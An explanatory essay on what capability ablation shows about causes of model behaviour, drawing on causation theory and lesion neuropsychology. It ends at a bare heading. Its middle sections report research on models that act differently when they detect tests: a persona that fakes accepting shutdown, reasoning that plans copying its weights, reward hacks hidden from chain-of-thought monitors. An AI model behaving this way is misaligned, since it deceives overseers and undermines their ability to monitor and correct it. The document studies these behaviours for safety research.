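# What capability ablation experiments reveal about the causes of model behavior

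## What it means to remove a capability and watch the behavior

In a capability ablation experiment, researchers remove a skill or body of knowledge from an AI model and measure how the model's behavior changes. "Ablation" is a medical word for removing tissue, and physiologists learned what many organs do in a similar way, by cutting them out of animals. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, use these experiments to explain why models behave as they do. For example, if a model stops misbehaving after it loses a skill, they want to know whether the skill caused the misbehavior.

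On its own, the result shows only that the misbehavior did not occur under the test conditions after the researchers intervened. Whether the lost skill was the cause depends on what the intervention removed, what else it disturbed, and what one means by "cause". No design document contains the answer, because people specify how these models learn but not what they learn, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks.

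### Capability and propensity

A capability is something a model can do when it tries, such as translating French, while a propensity is something it tends to do when the choice is open, such as flattering the user. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) qualifies the first definition by saying that a capable model would usually succeed if it tried, barring unfavorable circumstances. A model can have a capability without the matching propensity. The paper's example is a model that knows how to instruct somebody in developing a bioweapon but refrains from doing so.

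*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) models capabilities and propensities with different curves. For capabilities, it uses a standard model from psychological testing, in which the probability of success on a task is σ(a(θ − b)). Here θ is the level of the capability, b is the difficulty of the task, a is how sharply failure gives way to success, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. More capability never lowers the probability of success, but a propensity can be too strong or too weak. The paper therefore models propensities by multiplying a rising curve by a falling one, so that success is most likely in a band between the extremes. For example, a model might be offered a certain $10, an even chance of $30, or a 1% chance of $500. The second option is worth the most on average, but a model that can do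 the arithmetic will still miss it if it is too risk-averse or too risk-seeking. In tests on six families of language models, capability and propensity together predicted performance better than either did alone.

*PropensityBench* (2025), a test of models' tendency to take unsafe actions in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, found only a weak correlation, about 0.10, between general language ability and safety across models. That correlation does not show whether a particular skill causes a particular behavior. Researchers can investigate this with an ablation, in which they remove one skill (the target capability) and see whether the behavior they want to explain (the target behavior) changes.

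### Three ways to take a skill away

A language model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training sets and that determine how the model turns input into output. Its activations are the temporary numbers the model computes with those weights, layer by layer, from a particular input. Fine-tuning changes the weights by training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples.

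In run-time ablation, the researcher overwrites a component's activation while the model runs, replacing it with zero, its average over ordinary text, or its value on an unrelated input. The weights don't change, so the same model can answer the same prompt with and without the component. The weakness is that this method removes a component rather than a skill, so the researcher has to show separately that the skill depends on that component.

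Unlearning is further training meant to make a model lose specific knowledge or a specific skill. *Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* (Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual setup as one set of material to forget and another to retain. The researcher specifies the skill with examples and doesn't need to know where in the network it is. Terms vary between papers, and *SCALPEL* (Fu, Duan and Cai, 2026) uses "capability ablation" for a compact edit to the weights.

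The most thorough method is to leave the material out of the original training data. It is also the most expensive, because it requires training a model from scratch, and it means comparing two models instead of two states of one model. It can also fail. Siddiqui and colleagues note that developers have to identify nearly all the data that give rise to the capability, and that a model may still infer the missing information from harmless sources. A filter that blocks a model's answers after they are generated removes nothing from the model, so it is not an ablation.

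### Necessary, sufficient, contributing, enabling

Ablation relies on the everyday idea that a cause makes a difference, meaning that the effect would not have happened without it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) presents this as the guiding idea of David Lewis's 1973 theory. But it also notes that, as Lewis recognized, something can be a cause even if the effect would have happened without it.

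A skill is necessary for a behavior if the behavior does not occur without it, and sufficient if the behavior occurs whenever the skill is present. Deletion tests whether a skill is necessary. Testing whether it is sufficient requires adding something and seeing whether the behavior appears. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, pairs the two operations this way and notes that each result holds only for the inputs and contexts tested. *Consilience in Causation* argues that necessity and sufficiency vary independently and that both come in degrees. In memory research, for example, several studies had argued that the dentate gyrus, a part of the brain's hippocampus, is not necessary for retrieving a memory. According to *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain*, anyone who had planned experiments from those studies alone might have overlooked that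 it can be sufficient.

Most causes that people cite in ordinary life are neither necessary nor sufficient for their effects. When investigators say that a short-circuit caused a house fire, they know that an overturned oil stove could also have started one, and that the short-circuit would not have done so without flammable material nearby. *Causes and Conditions* (Mackie, 1965) analyzes such a cause as an indispensable part of a set of conditions that is sufficient for the fire, though other sets would also have been sufficient. "The skill contributed to the behavior" usually has this sense. In Mackie's formula, "AX or Y", the skill A and other conditions X produce the behavior together but not separately, and some alternative Y would also produce it.

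Removing a capability can stop a behavior that the capability enabled but did not motivate. A model that cannot read does not deceive anyone in writing, but this does not show that literacy makes models dishonest. Frühstückl's *Interactive causes and causal selection* defines an enabling factor as one that decides whether some other factor has any effect, as oxygen decides whether a spark starts a fire. An older view, which the paper traces to John Stuart Mill and Lewis, holds that there is no objective basis for calling the spark the cause and the oxygen a mere condition. Deletion experiments give that view some support, because removing either the oxygen or, ordinarily, the spark prevents the fire. Frühstückl answers that the roles still differ, because enough heat can start a fire in oxygen without a spark, while a spark without oxygen does nothing. In a language model, the practical sign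 of an enabling skill is that removing it affects a broad range of behavior. Removing the ability to read eliminates honest and dishonest writing together, so an experimenter who measures only dishonest writing cannot tell an enabling condition from a motive.

A loss of capability is easy to mistake for an improvement in behavior. In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put eight AI agents that operate smartphones through 700 risky moments, such as a payment page appearing while the agent is trying to download a song. They scored each response as safe, unsafe, or not useful. One agent, AutoGLM 9B, avoided harm in 90.5% of cases, but it took the safe action in only 19.0% and did nothing useful in 71.5%. When the researchers withheld the agents' view of the screen, a crude capability ablation, useless actions became more common. Anyone counting only harmful outcomes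 could have mistaken this for an improvement in safety. Honesty tests are open to the same error. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a risk assessment of a coding model, treats a lapse in honesty as an output that contradicts the model's own knowledge. Removing that knowledge would make such lapses impossible without changing the model's disposition to be honest.

### Two routes to one behavior

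Suppose a coding model passes automated tests without solving the underlying problems. It normally does this both by editing the test file and by hard-coding, which means writing a program that simply returns the answers the tests expect. If we remove its ability to edit test files, it still cheats, because the hard-coded answers still pass. Hard-coding requires two skills, finding the expected answers and writing code that returns them. If the model has no other way to cheat, removing either skill stops the cheating.

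| Skill A | Skill B | Does it cheat, if either skill is enough? | Does it cheat, if it must have both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| present | present | yes | yes |
| deleted | present | yes | no |
| present | deleted | yes | no |
| deleted | deleted | no | no |

When either of two skills is enough to produce a behavior, deleting just one changes nothing, even if both were active beforehand. Only deleting both reveals that they mattered. In a model that can cheat in several ways, finding the expected answers plays the same causal role as the short-circuit in Mackie's example. It is a necessary part of one method that is sufficient for cheating, but the model has other methods.

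Real models produce probabilities, and the difference between the two columns can be due to a threshold. Suppose each skill adds 8 points to a score, and the logistic curve σ turns the score into a probability of cheating. If the score starts at −4, the intact model cheats more than 99.9% of the time, a model without one of the skills 98%, and a model without either 2%. If the score starts at −12 instead, the intact model cheats 98% of the time, and removing either skill lowers the rate to 2%. Each skill contributes the same 8 points in both models. The effect of removing one skill therefore depends on the score the rest of the system produces, as well as on what the skill contributes.

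Philosophers call an effect overdetermined when it has two or more causes and any one of them would have been enough. In the standard example, Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have broken it. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that this problem arises far more in neural networks than in everyday life, because a single layer contains many neurons, some of which are likely to have similar effects, and engineers can often prune a network without much loss of performance. If so, researchers who delete one component at a time will systematically miss causes. Mueller also describes preemption, in which one cause produces the effect and a backup would have produced it otherwise. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle, but Billy's would have broken it without hers. Mueller expects deletion to find the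 active cause in such cases, but that can only be right if the backup makes up for less than the whole loss, or if the researcher measures something finer than whether the bottle broke.

Mueller conceded in 2024 that nobody had demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and that several causes of one effect often add up, in which case each remains detectable. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) supplies some of the missing evidence. It removed one or two of the connections that feed the same component and measured how far the model's output shifted. At some components, a single removal had little effect. At others, one removal did about as much damage as two, and at a third group the damage added up. These results show redundancy among individual connections, and a whole skill may behave differently.

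Running the experiment in both directions, by deleting components and restoring them, is a partial remedy. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains why. If either of two components is enough to produce the behavior, deleting one from the intact model has no visible effect, but restoring one to a model that lacks both brings the behavior back. If the behavior requires both, deleting one disrupts it, but restoring only one to a model that lacks both does not bring it back.

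### What the simple inference takes for granted

Researchers who remove a skill may conclude that it caused a behavior if the behavior stops, or that it played no part if nothing changes. Either conclusion depends on four assumptions, and neurologists, geneticists and language-model researchers have all seen some of them fail.

One assumption behind a capability ablation experiment is that the skill is really gone. Siddiqui and colleagues report that training on demonstrations or human preferences mostly suppresses capabilities rather than removing them. Unlearning is meant to remove them, but recent evidence suggests that traces can survive and later re-emerge. If the target behavior persists after training meant to remove a skill, that skill may still be producing it.

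The ablation must also remove only the target skill, a property called selectivity. Fine-tuning changes weights that many skills share, so the behavior may disappear because of unintended damage. Neurologists cannot choose which part of the brain a stroke damages, so they look for a double dissociation, in which one injury impairs task A more than task B and another injury does the reverse.

The inference also assumes that nothing compensated for the loss. Compensation is a change elsewhere in the system that makes up for what was lost and so hides its role. Unlike in the case of the two rocks, the substitute may have been inactive while the system was intact. A model can develop a substitute over many steps of further training. A run-time ablation allows no new learning, but a backup that already exists can still take over.

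Finally, the altered model has to be informative about the original one. Deleting an activation can put a network into a state that no real input would produce. Mueller passes on an example from the researcher Neel Nanda in which the activations of two neurons always lie on a circle. Replacing both with their averages puts the pair at the center, where it never is in normal operation, so any odd behavior that follows may reflect only that unusual state. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that an intervention which changes how often a model refuses requests supports a claim about the tested conditions, but does not establish that the researchers have found the refusal mechanism. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) cautions that showing a component is necessary does not identify what information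 it carries or why the model needs it. Conclusions about the original are even less direct when developers train a separate model from scratch without the skill, because that model's good behavior is evidence about the original only to the extent that the two are otherwise alike.

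## Two models trained to stop reasoning about being tested

Many language models write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they answer. If a model remarks in its reasoning that a request looks like a test, it may behave better than it would with a real user. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's recognition that it is being tested, and they usually measure it by having another model search the reasoning for such remarks.

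In 2026, experimenters investigated whether models' remarks about being tested cause the change in their behavior. They trained two models that act differently under test to stop making these remarks, then tested them again. One model almost stopped acting differently, while the other continued. The training targeted the habit of making the remarks, so either model may still have been able to recognize a test.

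### How each model learned its test behavior

Both were model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to show a behavior so that researchers can study it. Tim Hua and colleagues built the first from Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B, an openly available model. When tested, it adds type hints to Python code. These optional labels state what kind of value a function takes or returns, and they are harmless and easy to count.

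Hua's group first trained the model on about 116 million tokens (word fragments) of invented documents. According to these documents, the model writes type hints during evaluations but not in deployment (ordinary use), and a company called Wood Labs evaluates AI models. The model has to combine these two claims to write type hints when it sees the name Wood Labs. The group then gave it coding questions framed as evaluations, kept the answers that contained type hints, and trained it on those, repeating the process four times.

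The second model, RogueQwen, started as Qwen3-32B. Its makers gave it a hidden persona with an overwhelming drive to keep existing. Whenever it suspects a test, it masks this drive with extreme flattery and accepts being shut down, which the persona would otherwise resist. The makers have not published a full account of the training, so the experimenters relied on the released weights and private communication. In a later round of training, the makers deleted the written reasoning from half of the examples that taught the test behavior, so RogueQwen also learned to flatter without reasoning first.

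### Preference training on the reasoning alone

To remove the remarks, the experimenters used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of texts to make the preferred text more likely relative to the rejected one. The rejected text in each pair was the model's own reasoning, and the preferred text was the same reasoning without the sentences about being tested or deployed. A language model marked those sentences, and the experimenters dropped any example that made no sense without them. Both texts stopped at the end of the reasoning, so the training did not include answers.

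For a preferred text c and a rejected text r, DPO minimizes −log σ(β(Δ(c) − Δ(r))). Here Δ is the change in a text's log-probability since training began, σ is the S-shaped curve from the previous section, and β, which was 0.1 in these experiments, controls how far the model can move from its starting point before the training signal weakens. Because c and r differ mainly in the deleted sentences, the easiest way to reduce the loss is to make those sentences less likely.

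The prompts in the training pairs were everyday requests, such as one for a sunscreen that suits oily skin, under a notice that the session was an evaluation. The experimenters kept 500 pairs for the type-hint model and 527 for RogueQwen. The pairs left out the cues and topics that the experimenters planned to use later. The type-hint model's pairs didn't mention coding or Wood Labs. RogueQwen's pairs didn't mention flattery, and none of its prompts announced an alignment audit or asked about the model's own survival.

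The training pairs had to leave out the target behavior because the experiment was meant to show whether that behavior depends on the reasoning. If the pairs had penalized plans to flatter, that penalty could have directly caused a later drop in flattery. RogueQwen often mentioned testing and flattery in the same sentence, noting that a conversation was not an audit and so needed no flattery, and the experimenters discarded every such example. The pairs also left out the later cues, because a model trained on prompts that mention Wood Labs might learn only to keep quiet about Wood Labs, and a developer working with an ordinary model would not know in advance which cues it responds to.

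### The results

The type-hint model answered 256 coding questions with and without a mention of Wood Labs in its instructions. RogueQwen answered three sets of 200 questions, each asked once plainly and once as part of a supposed alignment audit. Two sets were about its own continuity, such as an imminent shutdown, and the third was about routine office work. When asked plainly, the continuity questions led RogueQwen's original reasoning to raise the possibility of a test 98% of the time, compared with 20% for the office questions. The continuity questions were therefore a test cue in themselves, and only the plain office questions counted as ordinary use.

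The type-hint model went through its training pairs once. The table gives RogueQwen's results after two passes, or epochs.

| Measure | Type-hint model | RogueQwen |
|---|---|---|
| Stated awareness, test cue present | 22% before, about 0% after | 99% before, 67% after |
| Stated awareness, ordinary use | 4% before, 0% after | 20% before, 0% after |
| Test behavior, test cue present | type hints: 14% before, 3% after | flattery: no fall, about 86–89% |
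| Test behavior, ordinary use | type hints: 6% before, 1% after | flattery: 10% before, 29% after |
| Unfinished answers | about 3% before, about 17% after | 0.2% before, 12.2% after |

RogueQwen's acceptance of shutdown did not change either, but its reasoning changed in a way that the training had not targeted. Plans to preserve itself, deceive people or sabotage their work appeared in 8% of its reasoning under test cues at the start, 13% after one epoch and 25% after two. In one example, a user mentions that temporary containers will be stopped that night and asks whether there is anything to save. In its reasoning, the retrained model treats the shutdown as real and proposes copying its weights to a safer place. It then thanks the user warmly in its answer and does not try to copy the weights.

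The experimenters also trained RogueQwen for five epochs. Stated awareness of being tested fell to about 30% and flattery to about 72%, but 58.7% of the answers hit the length limit before they were complete. The experimenters were right to exclude this version from their interpretation, because damage on that scale could have reduced flattery even if the drop in stated awareness had no effect. This leaves no usable version of RogueQwen that came close to never mentioning that it was being tested.

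### Why the flattery survived

The experimenters propose that RogueQwen has a reflex in which a test cue directly triggers flattery, regardless of its reasoning, and that training on the reasoning cannot change that connection. They think the type-hint model, by contrast, adds type hints because it has reasoned that it is being tested.

The best evidence for this comes from a separate, simpler ablation, in which the experimenters switched off written reasoning in both models before any preference training. Under test cues, RogueQwen still flattered in nearly 100% of its answers, while the type-hint model's use of type hints fell to its rate in ordinary use. So flattery, which did not need written reasoning, was also the behavior that survived training against reasoning about being tested. Even the type-hint model did not depend entirely on written reasoning. With more explicit cues and still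 no reasoning, it used type hints in 15% of answers, compared with 6% in ordinary use.

RogueQwen's own answers support the same conclusion. Among responses under test cues whose reasoning concluded that the situation was real, 19% contained flattery before training, 43% after one epoch and 69% after two. This group grew from 145 responses to 360, an increase of 215, while the number with flattery rose from about 28 to 248, an increase of about 220. That is roughly what one would expect if the training had changed the conclusion in the reasoning but not the answers.

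Another possible explanation is that the suppression was too weak. After two epochs, RogueQwen's reasoning still identified a test in 89% of responses when a question about its continuity came inside an audit, compared with 18% when the same kind of question came without one. The training data may be part of the reason. RogueQwen rarely identifies a plain announcement of a capability evaluation as a test, so many of the deleted sentences probably dismissed the idea of a test, as in the sunscreen example, where the reasoning concludes that the user is probably genuine. The type-hint model's pairs came from prompts with more obvious cues, and they targeted statements that a test was under way. But weak suppression cannot fully explain the result, because flattery was common even when the reasoning had concluded that the situation was real.

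The two models have different base models, behaviors and cues. One was made by adding a small set of weights to an existing model, and the other by retraining all of the weights. Comparing them therefore cannot show which difference mattered. A cleaner test of the reflex explanation would compare two copies of RogueQwen, only one of which had gone through the round without reasoning.

It is also unclear which of the two is more like an ordinary model, and the experimenters take no position. Research on models without such training is divided. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) contrasts two findings. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found that stated awareness had little causal effect on the benchmark answers of open reasoning models, while Aranguri and Bloom found that it made the model Kimi K2.5 refuse more requests on a safety benchmark.

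### Did the type hints really follow the reasoning?

The type-hint result is less clear than it looks. After training, the model's remarks about being tested disappeared, and its rate of the behavior under test fell to 3%. The experimenters concluded that the test behavior was gone, partly because 3% is below the original model's 6% rate in ordinary use. But the rate in ordinary use also fell, to 1%, so the gap between the two conditions shrank from 8 percentage points to 2. Much of the drop under test therefore also occurred in ordinary use, where there was hardly any stated awareness to remove.

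A general loss of the type-hint habit would explain these numbers about as well. Suppose, as in the cheating example of the previous section, that σ converts a score into the probability of type hints. Rates of 14% and 6% correspond to scores of about −1.8 and −2.75. Subtracting 1.75 from both scores gives probabilities of about 3% and 1%, the rates the experimenters observed. In that case, training lowered the score by the same amount everywhere, and the test cue still changes it as much as before. We can't distinguish this from a real loss of the test behavior using the rounded percentages.

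A general loss is plausible, because the training clearly did some damage. About 17% of the retrained model's answers were incomplete at the 2,048-token limit, and the experimenters excluded incomplete answers from all the rates. If all of them would have contained type hints, the true rate would be about 19%, higher than before training. That assumption is extreme, but a much milder one would still change the size of the effect. A sham control, in which another copy is trained to drop equally common sentences about something irrelevant, would have shown how much of the decline comes from this kind of training in general.

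### Silence and recognition

Even if the type hints disappeared because the remarks did, the model may not have lost the ability to recognize a test. It may still have recognized Wood Labs but not acted on it because its behavior depended on writing the thought down. The experimenters changed a propensity, the tendency to mention tests, but did not measure the capability to recognize them afterwards. They could have asked the retrained models directly whether a prompt came from a test, although a correct answer would not have shown that the model had noticed this during the original task.

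Models can recognize tests without saying so. When the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, asked after an interaction whether it had been a test, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of the tests and its successor, Opus 4.6, identified 45.5%. Yet the rate of spontaneous mentions of being tested fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites these figures as a reason not to assume that a model that mentions tests less often is less aware of them.

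Donnelly's group then built a model to recognize tests without mentioning them in its reasoning. They first trained Qwen3.5-27B on invented documents about a family of models that put a section sign (§) in their answers whenever they believe they are being tested. They then used DPO on edited reasoning, much as the experimenters had, to suppress mentions of testing. On MMLU, a standard general-knowledge exam, the finished model's reasoning mentioned a test question 17% of the time, half the original model's rate, while the sign appeared in 99.7% of its answers.

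This shows that preference training against remarks about being tested can leave recognition in place, at least when something else in the training supports it. Donnelly and colleagues supported it by rewarding the sign on evaluation questions during the same DPO phase. The type-hint model and RogueQwen were trained without such a reward. The sign is also an imperfect measure of recognition. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, it appeared in only 5% of answers, but in 94.3% when the instructions said that the session was an evaluation. The model seems to react mostly to prompts that look like exam questions.

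Researchers can also remove the remarks about being tested without training the model further, which avoids the possibility that the training damaged it. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams took a Nemotron model trained to use type hints more often under evaluation and regenerated parts of its reasoning until their checks found no mention of a test. The model still used type hints more often in test-like contexts, by 7 percentage points, and in a smaller Qwen3.5 model the remaining difference was 65 points. Kroiz, Kocher and Hua also give evidence of unstated evaluation awareness in *Can Models be Evaluation Aware Without Explicit Verbalization?* If a Nemotron model keeps some of its test behavior when only the remarks are removed, the near-total loss after DPO probably involved more than their removal. DPO may also have weakened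 the model's recognition of tests or its use of type hints in general, which would be consistent with the scores above.

A search for remarks can also miss some of them. At OpenAI, Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied reasoning about grading and oversight in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026). As reinforcement learning went on, the model increasingly used words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whoever might be checking its work, and they found this only through extensive manual reading. In one of OpenAI's test scenarios, where a model is under pressure to falsify a log, such reasoning fell from 54.9% of samples late in that training to 2.7% in the deployed model, and misconduct fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. This is the type-hint pattern in a model that people used, and the researchers could not yet say whether the model had stopped thinking about oversight or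 had only stopped mentioning it.

Looking inside the network does not yet settle such cases. Donnelly and colleagues tried to predict from a model's activations whether the section sign would appear. They used ten linear probes, which are simple classifiers, and two newer families of methods, but none consistently did better than chance.

### Pressure on the reasoning in a Google training run

Google has reported a similar pattern with reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended. To estimate the effect of training on written reasoning, Google analyzed a small existing run that had put direct pressure on a model's reasoning. The run was not part of any production model.

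Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning during training. Features of the solutions that usually indicate hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

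If the number of hacks grew in line with those features, then for every 100 hacks at the start, 11 of them silent, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them silent. Silent hacks would have roughly quadrupled, while openly discussed ones would have fallen by only about a tenth. This estimate is rough because the features are only a sign of hacking, but it shows how much the drop in hacking terms would have misled anyone monitoring only the reasoning.

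Google's experiment included a comparison that the two-model experiment lacked, a similar run in which the training process could not see the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant throughout that run, so the pressure on the reasoning probably caused the drop in mentions. The comparison does not show that this pressure also caused the extra hacking, which a model might have learned anyway because hacking can earn reward. The experiments also differ in what was trained. The type-hint model and RogueQwen were never trained on their answers, but reinforcement learning normally rewards the solution as well, so a model trained like Google's can gain by continuing to hack while writing about it less.

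The blogger thezvi, in *The Most Forbidden Technique*, argues that developers should never train on the signals they use to detect misbehavior, because the model will learn to hide it. The experimenters agree when it comes to new models, and do not encourage anyone to train one with their method. Anthropic has accidentally trained on such signals more than once. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes one error that exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function. It affected several models, including Opus 4.6, which recognized tests more often than its predecessor but mentioned them less. Nobody has shown that the error caused the drop in mentions, but the error is one more reason not to interpret that drop as a loss of awareness.

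## Brain lesions and the double dissociation

The type-hint model used fewer type hints after its training, but general damage could explain that drop about as well as the loss of its remarks about testing could. Neuropsychologists, who study the mind through the effects of brain injury, face this problem with every patient. A stroke rarely damages only the tissue behind one ability, and researchers can't give another patient a sham stroke as a control. Since the 1950s, they have mainly dealt with this by looking for pairs of patients with opposite losses.

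### Two patients with opposite memory loss

Surgeons removed parts of both temporal lobes from patient HM. Afterwards HM could not commit new events to long-term memory, but could still repeat six digits in order and five in reverse, so short-term memory was intact. According to the dominant theory of the 1960s, information reaches long-term memory only through short-term memory. HM's case fitted that theory, because long-term memory could need everything short-term memory needs plus something the surgery had removed.

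A second patient, KF, had the opposite problem after a severe head injury. Given two digits, KF could recall only the first, but learned new pairs of words normally. When the psychologist Elizabeth Warrington first described the case to her colleague Tim Shallice, he told her it was "theoretically impossible". *Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010) explains the method using HM and KF, whose opposite losses form a double dissociation. KF's case shifted support toward theories in which information can enter long-term memory without passing through the store that digit tests measure.

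The term "double dissociation" comes from Hans-Lukas Teuber, who asked in 1955 whether the temporal lobes specialize in vision. Damage there makes it harder to tell things apart by sight. Teuber pointed out that even if touch is unaffected, both abilities may depend on the temporal lobes, with sight the more fragile of the two. Karl Lashley had reported something similar in rats. Destroying more than 15% of the cortex seriously disturbed a rat's ability to run a complex maze, while the habit of running a simpler maze survived the loss of up to 50%, and neither depended on a particular area. Teuber therefore wanted a second lesion, in another place, that impaired touch and spared sight. He wrote that "conclusive proof" required this combination, but another neuropsychologist, Lawrence Weiskrantz, later described the inference as a pragmatic argument that lacks logical certainty.

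Teuber wanted to locate functions in the brain, so he required the two injuries to be in different places. Later researchers dropped that requirement because they wanted to identify the parts of the mind, wherever they might be. Ptak, Doganci and Bourgeois (2021), in *From Action to Cognition*, consider this the major contribution of lesion studies.

According to Davies, the method rests on three assumptions: the mind has partly independent components, brain damage can impair or delete components but cannot add new ones, and all healthy people have the same components. Max Coltheart, one of the method's leading defenders, calls the second assumption subtractivity. A patient can still work around a loss under this assumption by using intact components in a new way, and some language models do something similar when researchers delete a component. The third assumption is much safer for language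 models than for people, because researchers can damage exact copies of the same model.

### One resource and two tasks

A single dissociation, in which a patient does well on one task and badly on another, is weak evidence that the tasks use separate systems. Shallice showed why in 1988 with an example like the following. If a patient reads 95% of common words correctly but only 60% of rare ones, both kinds of word may still draw on one resource, which the injury has reduced from 100 units to 60. Rare words demand more of that resource, so the remainder may be enough for nearly all common words but not for many rare ones. Shallice calls such a result a resource artifact.

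Real patients show equally lopsided losses. A patient known as KT read every regular word correctly but only 47% of irregular words, such as "pint", which does not rhyme with "tint". In *Connectionist Neuropsychology* (2005), Bullinaria explains how an artificial neural network can lose irregular words first even though it has no separate part for them. During training, the weight changes that help with "tint" also help with similar regular words, but they partly conflict with the changes needed for "pint". The network therefore learns regular words sooner and produces them with a larger margin over the threshold for a correct answer, so it takes more damage to lose them.

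A second patient with the opposite pattern does not always solve the problem. Suppose the score on task II equals the amount of resource left, while the score on task I stays at 95 until half the resource is gone and then collapses. Patient A, with 60 units left, scores 95 on task I and 60 on task II. Patient B, with 30 units left, scores 10 and 30. Patient A does better on task I than on task II, and patient B does the reverse, but they differ only in how much of the same resource they have lost.

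| Invented result | Patient A, tasks I and II | Patient B, tasks I and II | Can one shared resource explain it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single dissociation | 95 and 60 | none | Yes |
| Uncrossed double dissociation | 95 and 60 | 10 and 30 | Yes |
| Crossed double dissociation | 95 and 40 | 40 and 95 | No |

In the crossed case, A does better than B on task I and B does better than A on task II. A single resource cannot produce this pattern, assuming only that neither score falls as the resource increases. Let a and b be the amounts of the resource that patients A and B have left, and let f and g be the functions that turn an amount into a score on tasks I and II. Since A does better on task I, f(a) > f(b), which requires a > b. Since B does better on task II, g(b) > g(a), which requires b > a, and a and b cannot satisfy both conditions.

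The proof compares two patients' scores only within each task, so it does not matter which task is harder. Schmidt and Biafora (2023), in *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm*, use the same reasoning in research on unconscious perception. If a change to an experiment raises one measure and lowers another, the two measures cannot both rise with a single source of information. Schmidt and Biafora add that neither measure has to be at zero, which makes the pattern easier to demonstrate than a single dissociation in which one ability is absent.

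Further brain damage can sometimes improve performance. In *Technical considerations of a game-theoretical approach for lesion symptom mapping*, Zavaglia, Forkert and colleagues (2016) cite the Sprague effect, in which damage to the visual cortex impairs vision and a second injury, to a structure in the midbrain, partly restores it. A double dissociation could therefore arise even when both tasks depend on a single resource.

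### More than one part, but which parts?

A crossed double dissociation shows that the two tasks do not depend on a single resource in this simple way, but not that each task has a part of its own. Suppose both tasks use two parts, M and N. The score on task I is 80% of M's output plus 20% of N's, and the score on task II is 20% of M's plus 80% of N's. Damage that halves M's output lowers the score on task I from 100 to 60 and the score on task II from 100 to 90. Damage that halves N's output instead lowers the score on task I to 90 and the score on task II to 60. The pattern is crossed even though both parts contribute to both tasks.

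A double dissociation can occur even in a system that has no distinct parts. Shallice gives the example of two patients with blind spots in different places. One sees perfectly at 9 degrees from the center of gaze but not at 15, and the other sees at 15 but not at 9. The cells that handle the two positions belong to one continuous map, so it would be odd to call them separate systems.

In *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, Plaut (1995) produced a double dissociation in a single artificial network. Two patients together show the pattern. CAV could read 55% of abstract words but only 36% of concrete ones, while PW could read 67% of concrete words but only 13% of abstract ones. Plaut's network came from *Deep dyslexia* (Plaut and Shallice, 1993). It had 32 units for letters in particular positions, 98 for features of a word's meaning and 61 for speech sounds. Activity passed from letters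 to meaning and then to sound, through a layer of 10 hidden units at each step. Further "clean-up" units corrected imprecise patterns of meaning. The network learned 40 words, and the concrete ones had more features of meaning than the abstract ones.

Cutting connections between the letters and the first hidden layer mainly impaired abstract words, while cutting connections to the clean-up units for meaning mainly impaired concrete words. Nobody had built a module for either kind of word. *Commentary on Thomas* explains that the concrete words, which had many features, benefited more from the clean-up loop and depended less on the direct connections. Both sets of connections took part in reading both kinds of word, as M and N do in the invented example.

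Bullinaria accepts Plaut's result but not his title. The two locations contribute to the two kinds of word to different degrees, and whether that makes them modules depends on the definition of "module", a term Bullinaria suggests avoiding. He seems right to me about the network, but a neuropsychologist who had only CAV's and PW's scores would have been tempted to infer an "abstract word system", and in Plaut's network that inference would have been wrong.

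Chance can also produce double dissociations. Random lesions at the same location in Plaut's network sometimes caused one deficit and sometimes the other. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* (Juola and Plunkett, 2000) describes a network with a single route and a single mechanism in which apparent double dissociations are the two tails of a bell curve. If enough copies of the network are damaged at random, a few will do unusually badly on one task and a few on the other.

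Apparent double dissociations are mostly a problem of small networks, according to Bullinaria's work with Nick Chater. As they made a network larger, the double dissociations turned into single ones, with regular items always surviving longer. In a small network, one hidden unit can contribute more to an output than the total, because other units' contributions partly cancel it out, and removing that unit makes performance swing wildly. In one comparison, such large contributions were common with 30 hidden units and rare with 100. Even so, Bullinaria obtained a strong double dissociation from damage spread across a large network when he made the irregular items much more frequent than the regular ones, because frequency, like regularity, protects an item from damage. The relative decline of the two kinds of item also depended on whether he removed whole units or individual connections, so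 the kind of damage can matter as well as its location.

### Is it a proof?

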